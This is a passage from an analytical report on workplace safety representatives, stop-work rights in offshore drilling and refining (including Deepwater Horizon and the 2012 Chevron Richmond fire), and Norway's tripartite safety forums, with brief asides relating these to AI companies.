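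The effect on inspections is clearer. Sojourner and Yang (2022), in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, found that when a union won certification, government inspections became more frequent and a labour representative was present at a larger share of them. Inspectors also cited more violations and imposed higher penalties. The union helps to bring in the regulator, which is one of the main things representatives are supposed to do. Because this increases the number of violations recorded, that number is as misleading a measure of danger as reported injuries are.

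These studies' findings probably apply more to new unions than to established ones. A union that has just narrowly won an election may need years to build committees like the Mine Workers', so a small average effect is not very surprising.

Another study of close union elections suggests that measures that protect workers may not protect people living near the plant. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Schauf and Schoonjans, 2022) examined toxic waste at American plants from 1991 to 2020 and found that plants recycled, burned for energy and treated less of their waste on site after unionising. Handling waste is dangerous, so a union may have good reason to want less of it. But the people living nearby have no vote in union elections, and treating waste also reduces how much of it escapes from the plant.

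### Elected delegates in Spain

Spain's safety delegates resemble the representatives on British platforms more closely than the American unions do, since they do not have to belong to a union. Workers elect staff representatives, who choose the safety delegates from among themselves. *The Role of the Unitary Prevention Delegates in the Participative Management* (Payá Castiblanque, 2020) used interviews with managers and safety specialists at 5,147 workplaces in 2009. Of the workplaces with delegates, 94% had assessed their risks, compared with 72% of those without. Workplaces with delegates also had 36% lower odds of having had a minor accident in the previous two years, after allowing for size, industry and working conditions.

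Payá Castiblanque found no such difference for serious and fatal accidents. This is weak evidence that delegates fail to prevent them, because only 61 workplaces reported a serious accident and eight a fatal one. Respondents also had some reason to understate accidents. Because the survey was taken at a single date, it can't show whether the delegates came before or after the better safety record.

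The survey also found that employers with a delegate were less likely to consult workers directly about risk assessments, new technology or protective equipment. Some may have consulted the delegate instead of everyone else.

Recent evidence on representatives comes mainly from individual studies like these. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) covers research on a related question, the effect of inspections by governments and accident insurers.

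### Accounts from offshore

The North Sea offers no comparison like the one between union and non-union mines, because Britain's 1989 regulations gave workers on every crewed installation the right to elect representatives from the same date. Comparing accidents before and after 1989 would not help much either, because Britain also introduced a new regulator and the safety case within about three years. The offshore evidence is therefore mostly what workers and managers have told researchers, which can show how representatives succeed or fail but not how many accidents they prevent.

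For *Offshore Safety Management in the "New Era"*, Whyte, Tombs and Smith interviewed a small group of British offshore workers in the mid-1990s as a pilot for a larger project. They did not claim that the group was a representative sample. Most of the workers thought that the new committees were better than the earlier informal arrangements, but all agreed that fear of reprisal kept representatives from raising certain issues. These tended to be the more serious ones, which might interrupt production.

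A former representative said that if he complained that a welder's equipment was not earthed, the company would fix it quickly and use the repair to look good, but if he demanded that the company apply the rules on hazardous substances to a major job, it would refuse and he would lose his place on the platform. Another representative objected that a crew was lifting heavy equipment with winches designed to carry people. The installation manager, who was also in charge of the job, told him to "stick it or quit", and he was out of work soon afterwards.

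Workers saw most representatives as "compliant" and a few as "strong". Around half of those interviewed did not bother to take concerns to their representative. On some platforms foremen had begun to stand for the post, usually unopposed, so a worker who was afraid of the foreman had one fewer person to tell. Consultation on safety cases was also often limited. At one meeting workers asked for the lifeboats to be moved and learned that the company had already finalised the safety case.

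Whyte and colleagues also report a success. When an operator introduced shifts of three weeks on and three weeks off, a group of drillers said they could not work safely after two weeks. Their representative took this to the installation manager, who let them keep their old rota. Tiredness can lead to major accidents as well as minor ones, and letting them do so must have inconvenienced the company, so representatives could sometimes win on more than trivial matters.

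Norwegian delegates have stronger legal powers, but they describe some of the same difficulties. In *The safety representative under pressure*, Hovden, Lie and colleagues (2008) found a "huge gap" between delegates and managers in focus groups from the Norwegian oil and gas industry. Managers trusted formal safety systems more, while delegates put more weight on daily consultation and thought the climate for cooperation was worse. A later report by the research institutes IRIS and Fafo, summarised in Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *The safety service*, found that companies involved delegates too late and gave them too little time, that participation weakened as the chain of contractors grew longer, and that company safety departments were taking over parts of the delegates' role. The regulator said the report matched its own audits.

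These accounts may help to explain why the surveys disagree. A survey usually records that a workplace has a representative or a committee, so it cannot distinguish a trained representative with time and support from a foreman who stood unopposed. An average across the two may hide a real benefit from the first. Even committees are often missing in Britain, where only half of the 648 union safety representatives surveyed for *Health and Safety Reps in COVID-19* (Moore, Cai and colleagues, 2023) said that their organisation had one.

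### Why the statistics cannot settle the question for disasters

Major accidents are so rare that even a large reduction would be almost impossible to detect. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a country has 200 installations, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a major accident in any year. We would expect two major accidents over ten years, or 1.4 if safety representatives cut the risk by 30%.

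The 1.4 accidents are an average, and the actual number in any one decade depends heavily on luck. If the accidents are independent of each other, the chances of each number are as follows.

| Major accidents in ten years | Chance without representatives | Chance with a 30% lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 25% |
| One | 27% | 35% |
| Two | 27% | 24% |
| Three or more | 32% | 17% |

Even a decade without accidents would be weak evidence that representatives help, since it would happen about one time in seven without any improvement. Two accidents in a decade would be almost as likely with representatives as without them. Even if researchers knew the original risk exactly, they would need to watch the 200 installations for nearly 400 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction by the usual standard of significance.

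Ordinary injuries are an unreliable guide to the risk of disaster because the two often have different causes. Better handrails and gloves reduce falls and cuts, but they don't prevent a shutdown valve from failing to close or a maintenance permit from ending up in the wrong office. A platform's injury rate could therefore improve while its major hazards got worse. The interviews with British workers make this a particular concern for representatives, because the matters they could raise safely were mostly small ones.

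A single accident sometimes reveals a major hazard, as the rigger's death on Piper Alpha in 1987 could have done, but an injury rate would count it as one death like any other. Researchers could instead count gas leaks, which are far more common than explosions and closer to them in cause than most injuries are. But a good representative may get more leaks reported, and researchers would have to account for that.

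There is reasonably good evidence that representatives reduce ordinary injuries where they have a union behind them and power of their own. The strongest evidence is Morantz's finding on traumatic injuries, and the British and Spanish surveys mostly agree with it once researchers account for which workplaces have representatives. The size of the benefit is uncertain, and an elected representative without support may achieve much less. No study here shows that representatives reduce disasters, and with numbers like those above, no study of a single country's platforms could. The argument that they prevent disasters has to rest on investigators' findings about particular accidents, including whether workers knew about the danger and whether anyone with the power to act listened to them.

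## The right to stop dangerous work

Safety representatives usually have to persuade a manager to act, though some laws let workers or their representatives halt a dangerous job without asking permission. In a major-hazard industry this could be the most valuable power workers have, since halting a job in time may prevent a disaster. But on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010 and at a Chevron refinery in 2012, people with the authority to stop work saw signs of trouble and carried on.

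### Four powers

People use "the right to stop work" for four legal powers, which differ in who decides, how much of the work stops and who can restart it.

| Power | Who decides | What stops | Until when | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving danger (Britain, European Union) | Each worker, on a reasonable belief | That worker's own part in the job | The danger has passed | The employer, though the worker risks a tribunal finding the belief unreasonable |
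| Authority for everyone on site (US offshore) | Anyone working there | The dangerous job | The person with final authority on site declares it safe | The companies |
| A representative's halt (Norway, Sweden) | The safety representative | The dangerous job, for everyone | The regulator rules or, in Sweden, the two sides agree | The employer |
| The regulator's prohibition | An inspector | Whatever the order covers | The regulator lifts it or an appeal succeeds | The employer |

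In Britain, the *Employment Rights Act 1996* makes it unfair to dismiss employees for leaving a danger that they reasonably believed to be serious and imminent and could not reasonably have been expected to avert, or for refusing to return while it lasts. Brightmine's *Victimisation on health and safety grounds* traces this right to the European Union's Framework Directive on health and safety (89/391). The Act also forbids lesser punishments, and in May 2021 the government extended that protection to workers on looser contracts. It did so after a union had taken it to the High Court, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins.

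A worker's right to walk away from danger doesn't stop the job, because the employer can send someone else. A scaffolder who leaves because of a gas leak is protected if they reasonably believed it was dangerous, but they may not learn whether their belief was reasonable until a tribunal rules on it months later. The right is also less useful on an oil platform than on a building site, because there may be nowhere to go.

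US offshore rules (30 CFR 250.1930) require each operator to have procedures that give all personnel the authority to stop work or decline a task when there is an imminent danger. Anyone told to stop must comply immediately. The person in charge of the job must make sure that it stops in an orderly way, which matters because abandoning a job halfway can also be dangerous.

The American rule covers significant environmental harm as well as death and serious injury, whereas the Norwegian power covers only danger to employees. The wider scope would matter for stopping a training run at an AI company, for example, because most of the people at risk would be outside the workplace.

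The weakness of the American rule is that work can resume once the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides there is no imminent danger. That person may also be responsible for keeping the operation on schedule, and only has to put the decision in writing as soon as practicable. The rule doesn't require the worker who stopped the job to agree, or an inspector to review the decision.

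In Norway, a safety delegate may halt work for everyone if they think employees are in immediate danger and there is no other way to avert it. Management cannot restart the work until the regulator decides whether it may continue (Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority, *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*). The delegate must halt no more work than necessary and tell the employer why without delay. The delegate is not liable for any loss, so the employer bears the cost of a mistaken stoppage. British offshore representatives, by contrast, can only have such a danger reported to an inspector.

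Sweden has a similar procedure, which the Swedish Work Environment Authority describes in *Suspension of work by safety representatives*. The danger must be serious and immediate. The representative tells the employer that the work is suspended and records the reasons in writing. If the employer agrees about the danger, the two sides should fix it together, and work resumes when the representative is satisfied. If the employer disagrees, it must call the regulator, which normally inspects the workplace the same or next day and sometimes decides by telephone. The regulator then either prohibits the work or lets it resume immediately. Either side can appeal to a court within three weeks.

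The regulators' guidance on the power gives no figures for how often representatives halt work or how often regulators back them. A Swedish count would be hard to interpret anyway, because employers who accept a stoppage don't have to tell the regulator. The clearest cases would therefore be missing, and the share of stoppages that inspectors upheld would probably understate how often representatives were right. A low total could mean that representatives are afraid to use the power, or that managers fix hazards quickly because they know the representative could halt the job.

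Regulators can also stop work on their own initiative. In Britain, an inspector can serve a prohibition notice on an activity that involves a risk of serious personal injury. In Sweden, the regulator can seal premises or equipment to enforce a prohibition, under Section 10 of the Swedish Work Environment Act. These powers are stronger than any a worker has, but inspectors can use them only once they know about the danger.

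In 1993 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted Convention 174 on preventing major industrial accidents. Article 20 lets workers, within the scope of their job, interrupt an activity when their training and experience give them good reason to believe that a major accident is imminent. They must tell their supervisor or raise the alarm, either beforehand or as soon as possible afterwards, and their employer may not put them at a disadvantage for interrupting the work. The convention binds only countries that have ratified it.

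### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon was drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean owned the rig and employed the drilling crew, while BP had its own managers on board, called well-site leaders. On 20 April 2010 the crew was preparing to leave the well, which meant replacing the heavy drilling mud inside it with lighter sea water. The weight of the mud had been holding back the oil and gas, so the crew had to check that the cement at the bottom of the well would hold them back without the mud.

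They did this with a negative pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches for signs of fluid coming in from the rock. The drill pipe and two other pipes between the rig and the well, the kill and choke lines, should all have shown the same pressure, but the drill pipe showed 1,400 pounds per square inch and the other two showed none. In congressional material quoted in emptywheel's *BP Fixed a Negative Pressure Test Before the Well Blew* (2010), a BP executive named Dupree called the result unsatisfactory.

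The presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded that the pressure data showed fluid flowing into the well. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*, the commission thought that a fluid the crew had pumped in earlier might have clogged the kill line, which would explain the zero reading. But the people on the rig decided that the test had succeeded and went on to remove the mud. Oil and gas rose through the well and exploded less than two hours later, killing 11 workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, counted 17 injured people who went straight to hospital. The full number is unclear because others sought treatment later and 63 injury claims were still pending at the end of 2014.

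Transocean's crew had stop-work authority, as BTW Media notes, before a federal rule required it in 2013. The same account cites court testimony that BP's well-site leader had the final say on the test. To stop the job, a crew member would have had to overrule the customer's representative on what a gauge reading meant.

Fear may not have been the main problem, though. The people on the rig had persuaded themselves that the well was sealed, so they saw no danger to report. A right to stop work helps only if someone recognises the danger. The commission found that nobody had consulted the person most likely to recognise it, a knowledgeable BP engineer who was visiting the rig that day. It said that if anyone had consulted him or an engineer on shore, "the blowout might never have happened" (Claims Journal, 2011).

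### The Richmond refinery fire

Some people did recognise the danger at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, near San Francisco. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) uses interviews and records to reconstruct what happened on 6 August 2012. At about 3.50 pm, an operator on a routine check found a small puddle under a pipe carrying hot oil from the column that separates crude oil into its parts. The pipe was leaking about 40 drops a minute. Workers could not shut off that pipe alone, so stopping the leak meant shutting down the whole unit, which would take hours.

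The shift team leader and the operator's supervisor decided that the leak was serious but did not require a shutdown. Over the next two hours, about 40 people gathered at the site. Inspectors told them that the pipe was thinning from corrosion but, based on recent measurements, should last until 2016. The group concluded that something local, such as rubbing against a support, had probably caused the leak. They thought a contractor might be able to clamp it while the unit kept running, and decided to strip off the pipe's insulation to look.

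The inspectors' measurements were misleading. Corrosion had worn one section of the pipe much thinner than the parts next to it, because its steel contained very little silicon. Chevron's specialists had recommended inspecting every section of pipes like this one, but the refinery had not done so.

Firefighters first pulled at the insulation with a long hooked pole. The pipe moved, so they stopped and had contractors build a scaffold under it. When two firefighters climbed up and cut away the metal covering, white vapour came out and then the oil-soaked insulation caught fire. Their colleagues put the fire out, and the group decided to continue, using fire hoses to knock off the rest of the insulation. By then oil was spraying from the pipe. The managers decided to shut the unit down only at this point.

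A cloud of hot vapour engulfed 19 employees and ignited about two minutes later. Eighteen escaped just before it ignited, and the other, who was in a fire engine, escaped through the flames in his protective clothing. Six employees suffered minor injuries. In the following weeks around 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

Chevron's policy gave everyone the authority to stop unsafe work. Some of those present were uneasy about stripping the insulation, and some recommended shutting down the unit, but nobody formally used the authority. One told investigators that after giving his opinion, "I walked away because I let the head operator handle the decisions". Another asked whether the group should stop and reconsider, and a manager replied that this was an emergency and the job had to be done now. The person who had asked explained,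 "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

Others may not have known enough to object. Some firefighters thought the oil was at about 130°F. It was close to 640°F, hot enough to catch fire without a spark. Investigators learned from interviews that some of these firefighters would probably have raised concerns if they had known the actual temperature.

### What California changed

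After the fire, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that California let refinery workers and their representatives stop work they think is unsafe until the employer resolves the problem or the regulator intervenes. This would have been close to the Norwegian model. The state instead adopted a rule, section 5189.1 of Title 8 of its regulations, that divides the power into three parts, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations.

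Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Any employee may also recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut down all or part of it, but only that operator has the authority to do so. The employer must record every such recommendation and shutdown. Workers may also report hazards anonymously, and the employer must reply in writing to written reports within 30 days.

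This rule would have changed little on the day of the fire, since people did recommend a shutdown and left the decision to someone else. But it would have made clear that the operator could act without waiting for the managers, and it would have required the company to write down each recommendation, which makes it harder to dismiss. It also has an advantage over a general right to stop work, because shutting down a refinery unit badly is dangerous and the operator is the person who knows how to do it safely. But the Board's proposal would have protected workers better against an operator who takes the managers' side.

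California is revising the rule, and the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Proposed Action* includes a new definition of who counts as an employee representative. The public comment period closed in January 2026. SB 966, a bill in the California Legislature's 2025–26 session, proposed putting the same three-part procedure into statute and requiring employers to comply by April 2027.

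### Why workers hesitate

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) concluded in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* that whether workers stop a job depends on the procedures, the other people involved and the technical features of the job, as well as on their own willingness. Companies have often treated hesitation to stop work as a problem of confidence and responded with assertiveness training and policies telling workers they may do so, an approach that researchers have found too simple.

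Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, found that stopping was common, but that workers were mostly deciding how to do the job rather than trying to prevent an accident. A fitter who stops because a part doesn't fit is doing the job properly, and nobody minds. Workers used to stopping for such reasons may not be prepared to declare an entire operation unsafe, which means telling colleagues and supervisors that they have misjudged it.

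The record at Richmond fits this. Workers there had successfully used stop-work authority over problems such as skipped steps in a procedure, bad weather and missing protective equipment, but it failed when stopping meant shutting down a unit. British offshore workers described much the same pattern in the 1990s, when their representatives could safely raise small matters but not ones that would interrupt production.

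The Board also cites a 2010 survey of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, by the firm RAD Group. The workers reported intervening in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. They said they stayed silent mainly because they thought the other person would become angry or defensive, or that speaking up would not work. They were recalling their own behaviour, so the true rate may well be lower.

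### When workers use the right

A simple calculation helps to explain why workers with the authority to stop so often don't. Suppose a worker thinks there is a probability p that the danger is real. Let L be the harm that the worker would suffer in the accident, and C the personal cost of stopping the job, in blame and lost goodwill. The worker may pay C even when right, because a disaster that doesn't happen leaves little proof that it would have. Stopping is then worth it for the worker if

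p × L > C

But other people are usually present. If the worker thinks there is a probability q that someone else will stop the job in time, speaking up makes less difference, and the condition becomes

p × (1 − q) × L > C

If, in a made-up example, an accident would be 1,000 times worse for the worker than the blame for stopping work, it is worth stopping whenever the chance of an accident is above one in 1,000. If the worker is 90% sure that a manager will step in when necessary, the chance has to be above one in 100. Each of the 40 people around the leak at Richmond could have reasoned this way, and having so many people there made it easier to believe that somebody else would act.

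People don't actually do this calculation, and it leaves out the harm to others, which most of them would care about. But the two accidents and the calculation suggest the same five conditions for a stop right to work: a visible sign of danger, an agreed threshold for stopping, an easy restart, protection from blame and someone who can settle disputes quickly.

A visible sign of danger raises p. Anyone can see a missing harness, but at Richmond insulation hid the damaged pipe, and on the Deepwater Horizon the sign was a reading that people could explain away. Major hazards often build up out of sight, so companies have to make them visible through measurements and alarms, and tell the people at the site what the readings mean. At Richmond, it would have been easy to tell every firefighter the temperature of the oil.

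With an agreed threshold, nobody has to estimate p under pressure. On the day of the fire, Chevron had no written procedure for leaks. It now requires operators, inspectors and engineers to meet at a safe distance and answer a list of questions, including what probably caused the leak and whether the fluid is hot enough to ignite by itself. The procedure also lists situations in which the unit must be shut down, and the Board concluded that a leak like the one in 2012 would require a shutdown. A worker can point to the rule instead of accusing a manager of poor judgement. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon similarly found that neither company had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the pressure test.

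Research by Havinga and colleagues gives some reason for doubt here. They found that procedures rarely led anyone to stop, because they rarely changed the conditions of the work. A procedure that merely tells people to stop when a job is unsafe would fail for this reason. Chevron's is more specific, but the Board was judging only the written procedure.

The cost of restarting affects C, because a worker who needlessly stops an expensive operation can expect more blame. The Board had already made this point after a 1999 fire killed four people at the Tosco refinery in Martinez, California. Managers said the workers should have stopped the job. The Board replied that good planning prevents accidents better than relying on workers to stop a job, because once work has begun, idle contractors and equipment cost money and add to the pressure to finish.

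Companies can reduce this cost by making smaller stoppages possible. Norway's law limits delegates to halting only what they need to, and California's rule allows partial shutdowns. At Richmond, the shift team leader reduced the flow of oil, but the pipe stayed in use. The people on the Deepwater Horizon could have left the mud in place while they telephoned shore, which would have delayed the work without losing the well.

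Protection from blame lowers C directly. In a 2008 survey of the Richmond refinery's staff, 95% of operators and mechanics said they should stop any unsafe activity they saw, but only 68% said they did. The share of operators and mechanics who thought stopping work could get them in trouble rose from 7% to 12% by 2010. The Board also reported that the share of managers and engineers who would stop work at any time fell from 77% to 64%. It called that drop statistically significant, but only 47 managers and engineers answered in 2008, and in a standard comparison of the two groups, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than the rise among operators and mechanics.

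Chevron disputed the Board's description of its safety culture. According to Insurance Journal (2015), the company said several of its surveys showed that employees and contractors felt supported. Both claims could be true, since most workers may feel supported in general and still doubt that the company would back them if they shut down a unit.

Laws can protect workers from dismissal for stopping dangerous work and, as in Norway, from liability for the resulting losses, but they can't keep colleagues from getting angry. This is one argument for giving a representative the power to stop work. Stopping dangerous work is part of the representative's role, so colleagues are less likely to take it personally, and the representative is less likely to assume that someone else will do it.

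A quick arbiter settles the disagreement before it becomes a standoff. This also reassures employers, who may worry that representatives will stop work to gain an advantage in a pay dispute. Inspectors who arrive within a day can expose false claims as well as confirm real ones. For a technical question, the best arbiter may be an engineer with no stake in the schedule, like the one nobody consulted on the Deepwater Horizon.

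How quickly an inspector must arrive depends on the hazard. Swedish inspectors come the same day or the next, which is fast enough for an unsafe scaffold. At Richmond, the fire started only about two and a half hours after the discovery of the leak. No inspector could have been sure of getting there in time, so it mattered whether the unit ran or shut down while people argued. The unit kept running, and those who wanted to shut it down had to win the argument first. In Norway and Sweden, work that a representative has halted stays halted until the disagreement is resolved.

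## Tripartite bodies and workers' contact with the regulator

When a Norwegian safety delegate halts a job, the regulator decides whether it can resume. By then the rules for the job may be years old, and the regulator has already formed a view of the company. Workers can influence the rules or the regulator's view only if they have regular contact with the people who write and enforce the rules. Norway provides that contact through two standing forums, where unions, employers and government discuss offshore safety, and by giving workers a place in the regulator's meetings with companies. Britain and the United States offer less. AI company staff have no such contact, although governments now deal with their employers often.

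### Norway's two forums

The regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil, formerly the Petroleum Safety Authority), chairs both forums. According to Havtil's *Regulatory Forum*, the forum of that name, which discusses rules, began in 1986, and its members include nine union bodies, ranging from LO, a large trade union confederation, to unions for engineers and managers. Three associations represent employers, several other government agencies take part, and the energy ministry is an observer.

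Members of Regelverksforum see proposed rules before the public does. On 2 June 2026, the regulator presented its draft changes for the year, according to Havtil's *Referat fra møte i Regelverksforum 2. juni 2026* (2026). Members had two weeks to comment in writing before a public consultation starting around 1 July.

They can also raise problems on their own initiative. The minutes of the previous meeting, Havtil's *Referat fra møte i Regelverksforum 4. mars 2026* (2026), record a warning from SAFE, an energy workers' union, that cargo decks were too crowded, especially on supply ships. Havtil's specialist replied that companies had reported few such incidents, but added that full decks now came up at every inspection, when they used to come up only occasionally.

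Gullfaks Industriminne's *Who owns reality?*, a history of the oil industry, credits LO with starting the Safety Forum in 2000, though Havtil's account implies a slightly earlier date. According to Havtil's *The Safety Forum's mandate and strategic priorities*, major accidents should be a main theme of the Forum's meetings, and members should study near misses as well as disasters. They should also check that worker participation works all the way down the chain of contractors, where earlier research had found it weakest.

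Neither forum can force anyone to act. Offshore Energy's *Dialogue with EU Commission* reports on a scheme that unions had wanted for several years, preferably backed by law. The employers' association saw no need for another pilot project because it thought cooperation already worked well. The regulator had no power to order the scheme, so it reported the disagreement to the ministry.

Workers also meet the regulator at their own companies. Forseth and Rosness (2018), in *Dialogue in asymmetrical power relations*, drew on interviews with 105 officials, managers and workers' representatives. They report that, as a general principle, both managers and workers' representatives attend the regulator's meetings with a company. The regulator also publishes its inspection reports, accident investigations and letters to companies. A delegate can therefore hear what managers tell the regulator and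 later read the regulator's response.

### One set of figures

In the late 1990s, employers and unions could not agree on whether the industry was getting safer. Employers said that safety had never been better and pointed to low injury figures. Unions said it was no better than in the 1970s. The regulator observed that gas leaks were increasing and that a low number of injuries did not mean a low risk of disaster. Forseth and Rosness say the dispute threatened to end cooperation on safety.

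The Safety Forum responded with a project to measure the risk, which has produced a report every year since 2001. The project, known by its Norwegian initials RNNP, collects data from oil companies and rig owners on injuries, leaks, maintenance and safety equipment. Vinnem (2025), in *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas*, explains how it deals with the fact that major accidents are too rare to count. It counts events that could lead to one, such as a large gas leak, a loss of well control or a ship on a collision course. Each event has a weight, which is the number of deaths to expect from an event of that kind and severity on that type of installation. The risk indicator for a year is then

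risk indicator = sum of the weights of the year's events ÷ hours worked

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year had ten leaks weighted 0.02 each and one ship on a collision course weighted 0.1. The expected number of deaths would be 0.3. If people worked 40 million hours offshore that year, the indicator would be 0.75 expected deaths per 100 million hours. The real weights are estimates, and one severe event can change the result a lot, so the reports also give a three-year average.

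There were around 100 events of these kinds a year in the early 2000s, fewer than 40 in most years after 2013, and 26 in 2023. Gas leaks above a set size fell from about 40 a year to between five and ten. The latest report recorded 32 events in 2025, according to Havtil's *Møtereferat* (2026), the minutes of the Safety Forum's March meeting. Half concerned well control, and only one of those was serious. But the backlog of preventive maintenance had doubled in a year, and a company citing the fall in leaks would have to explain that increase.

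Every two years, the project also surveys everyone who visits an offshore installation during a six-week period on how they see the risks and the safety climate. If managers claim to speak for the crew, others can check that claim against the answers.

Vinnem says that both sides quickly accepted the first report as fact and that this settled the dispute. Havtil's *More than two decades of building trust* gives a similar account but adds that the parties still argue every year over which figures matter most. Neither source is neutral, since Vinnem helped design the method and Havtil produces the reports. Forseth and Rosness describe a more gradual recovery, in which political pressure and press attention also played a part. Nobody can say how much of the fall in leaks is due to the forums or the shared figures, because Norway has no similar oil industry without them. It is easier to believe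 that the project ended an argument about facts, a smaller achievement that most industries have not managed.

### Lifeboats and hotel ships

In March 2024 the union SAFE proposed in the Regulatory Forum that the rules should deal with hot surfaces in lifeboats and rescue boats. Havtil left the proposal out of its next updates. SAFE asked again at the meeting in March 2026, and Havtil promised a written answer, which it sent the next day. Havtil thought no change was necessary because the rules already required fire protection, control of ignition sources, and protection of people from dangerous surface temperatures.

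SAFE waited two years for an answer, and the regulator turned it down. But SAFE now had written reasons that it could challenge, and it had told the meeting that companies were not always complying with the existing rules. If that is true of the lifeboats, the regulator's answer covers what the rules require but not whether companies follow them.

A larger dispute concerns workers who sleep on a ship beside the platform and cross to work by gangway. Companies already did this at platforms that normally have no crew, and planned to extend it to crewed ones. Herland (2024, *Offshore Norge SOV seminar 23. september 2024*) spoke for SAFE at a seminar held by the oil companies' association. He said the association had begun work on the idea in autumn 2023 but that unions heard about it only in spring 2024. He also said the rules for these ships were missing or incomplete.

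The matter then went through the Regulatory Forum. In November 2025 all sides commented on the safety consequences at a workshop, according to Havtil's *Referat fra møte i Regelverksforum 26.-27. november 2025* (2025). Havtil sent the ministry an updated assessment. By June 2026 the ministry had given Havtil until 15 November to draft rule changes for possible wider use of the ships, and Havtil expected to hold an extra forum meeting before sending its draft.

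The unions therefore learned of the plan late from the companies, but they joined the discussion before the government had written any rules. By then the ministry was asking how the rules could allow more of what was planned, so the unions may have lost the chance to stop it and been left to argue about the conditions. The forums can block a plan entirely, as when the regulator brought them a disputed new well design and all three sides eventually rejected it.

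### Is the cooperation too comfortable?

SAFE waited two years for an answer about lifeboats, which is a long time, and the Regulatory Forum usually meets only about four times a year. Consultation on ordinary rule changes adds much less delay, because members comment for two weeks on a draft that must go out to the public anyway. SAFE's long wait seems to have come from the lack of a deadline for replying to proposals. A rule that the regulator must answer within, say, three months would fix this without weakening anyone's right to be heard.

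A more serious worry is that people who meet regularly may stop challenging each other. In January 2019 Norway's Auditor General, Riksrevisjonen, reported in *Petroleumstilsynet har liten påvirkning på oljeselskapenes sikkerhetsarbeid* that the regulator had little influence on the companies' safety work, had failed to detect serious safety problems and had not used sanctions when needed. The regulator had also let the Italian company Eni start up the Goliat platform in the Barents Sea before it was safe. In 2017 it halted production there because electrical faults had created a risk of a major accident.

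The regulator replied, in Havtil's *Report from the Auditor General* (2019), that it had already begun addressing most of the criticisms. Riksrevisjonen's *Investigation of the PSA's follow-up of health, safety and environment* also found that the regulator generally followed up incidents and reports of concern well. The auditors did not propose ending the cooperative approach. Forseth and Rosness quote ministry officials who had mixed feelings, which one summed up as "Impressed, but a little worried".

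Regular meetings with the regulator had not silenced the unions, whose complaints about rising incidents and weak sanctions helped to prompt the audit. Afterwards SAFE's branch at Equinor, Norway's largest oil company, wanted the government not to reappoint the regulator's director, according to Petro.no's *Safe mener Ptil-direktøren må gå av*. But the meetings had not made the regulator strict either. A regulator that talks to everybody can still leave a dangerous platform running if it lacks the power to impose fines or halt production, or the will to use that power.

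Norway's forums also have no seats for public interest groups, though they do include environmental agencies. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite used "tripartism" for a different arrangement, in which such groups take part in regulation. Without them, unions and employers could in principle agree on something that suits them both and harms other people. This matters less offshore, where the crew usually face the greatest danger.

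Financial pressure can strain cooperation too. The safety figures improved until around 2013 and then levelled off, around the time oil prices collapsed. Vinnem suspects a connection but says no one has established it. He cites a 2023 study by the consultancy Safetec, which found that suppliers had to renegotiate their contracts on much worse terms and concluded that the risks to workers would rise. He also reports the researcher Rolf Bye's hypothesis that Equinor is now so dominant that it loses little by giving safety and employee involvement a lower priority.

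Rosness and Forseth argue that conflict is part of how the system works. Their earlier chapter *Boxing and Dancing* describes unions and employers who fight when safety is under pressure and then cooperate again. After renewed strain in 2015 and 2016, a committee recommended that a joint working group examine the cooperation itself, and the Safety Forum took on the task, as Havtil's *Safety Forum report 2019* (2019) reports. In June 2026 union, employer and regulator representatives signed Energidepartementet's *Sikkerhet og arbeidsmiljø i havindustriene på norsk sokkel* (2026), a joint assessment for the energy ministry. According to NITO, an engineers' union that took part, they agreed that safety was stable and high, but the employees' side was more worried about where it was heading.

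This is good evidence that the forums survive a downturn, but weaker evidence that they protect workers during one, because the worse contract terms came from commercial decisions that the forums can discuss but not change.

Workers who belong to no union have no seat in either forum. They can vote for their safety delegate, and they receive the RNNP questionnaire. But in 2023 only 5,461 of the 28,225 recipients (19%) answered, and temporary staff and contractors have never made up more than about 5% of respondents in any year. Vinnem suspects that few contractors reply or even get the chance to. The workers with the least protection are therefore the hardest to hear from through the survey. He suggests a shorter questionnaire, which might reach more of them.

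### Britain, the European Union and the United States

Britain put unions and employers inside the regulator. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 required the minister to consult employers' organisations before appointing three members of the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw the inspectorate, and workers' organisations before appointing three others. The commission merged with the HSE in 2008, and the HSE's board kept the same pattern. A board member can influence the regulator's budget and priorities, which a member of a Norwegian forum cannot. But the board covers every industry, so offshore matters get only a small part of its attention. The HSE has also used an Offshore Industry Advisory Committee, with employer and worker members, for matters specific to oil and gas.

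The 1974 Act also requires any inspector who visits a workplace to give workers or their representatives factual information about the site, and about any action taken there, where they need it to stay informed about their safety. The inspector must give the employer the same information. Without this duty, a representative who reported a corroded pipe might have to rely on the manager to find out what the inspector had decided.

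After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the European Union adopted the Offshore Safety Directive (2013/30/EU), which requires member states to have a mechanism through which the regulator, companies and workers' representatives consult each other on standards and policies for preventing major accidents. Each country chooses the form, so a government could comply with something much less developed than Norway's forums, which took decades of argument to build.

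In the United States, workers' involvement depends more on the individual workplace. On land, federal law lets a representative of the employees accompany an inspector around the site. Offshore, operators must involve employees in their safety programmes, but unions have no standing forum like Norway's for discussing the rules with companies and the regulator. American offshore workers mostly contact the government individually, to report a danger.

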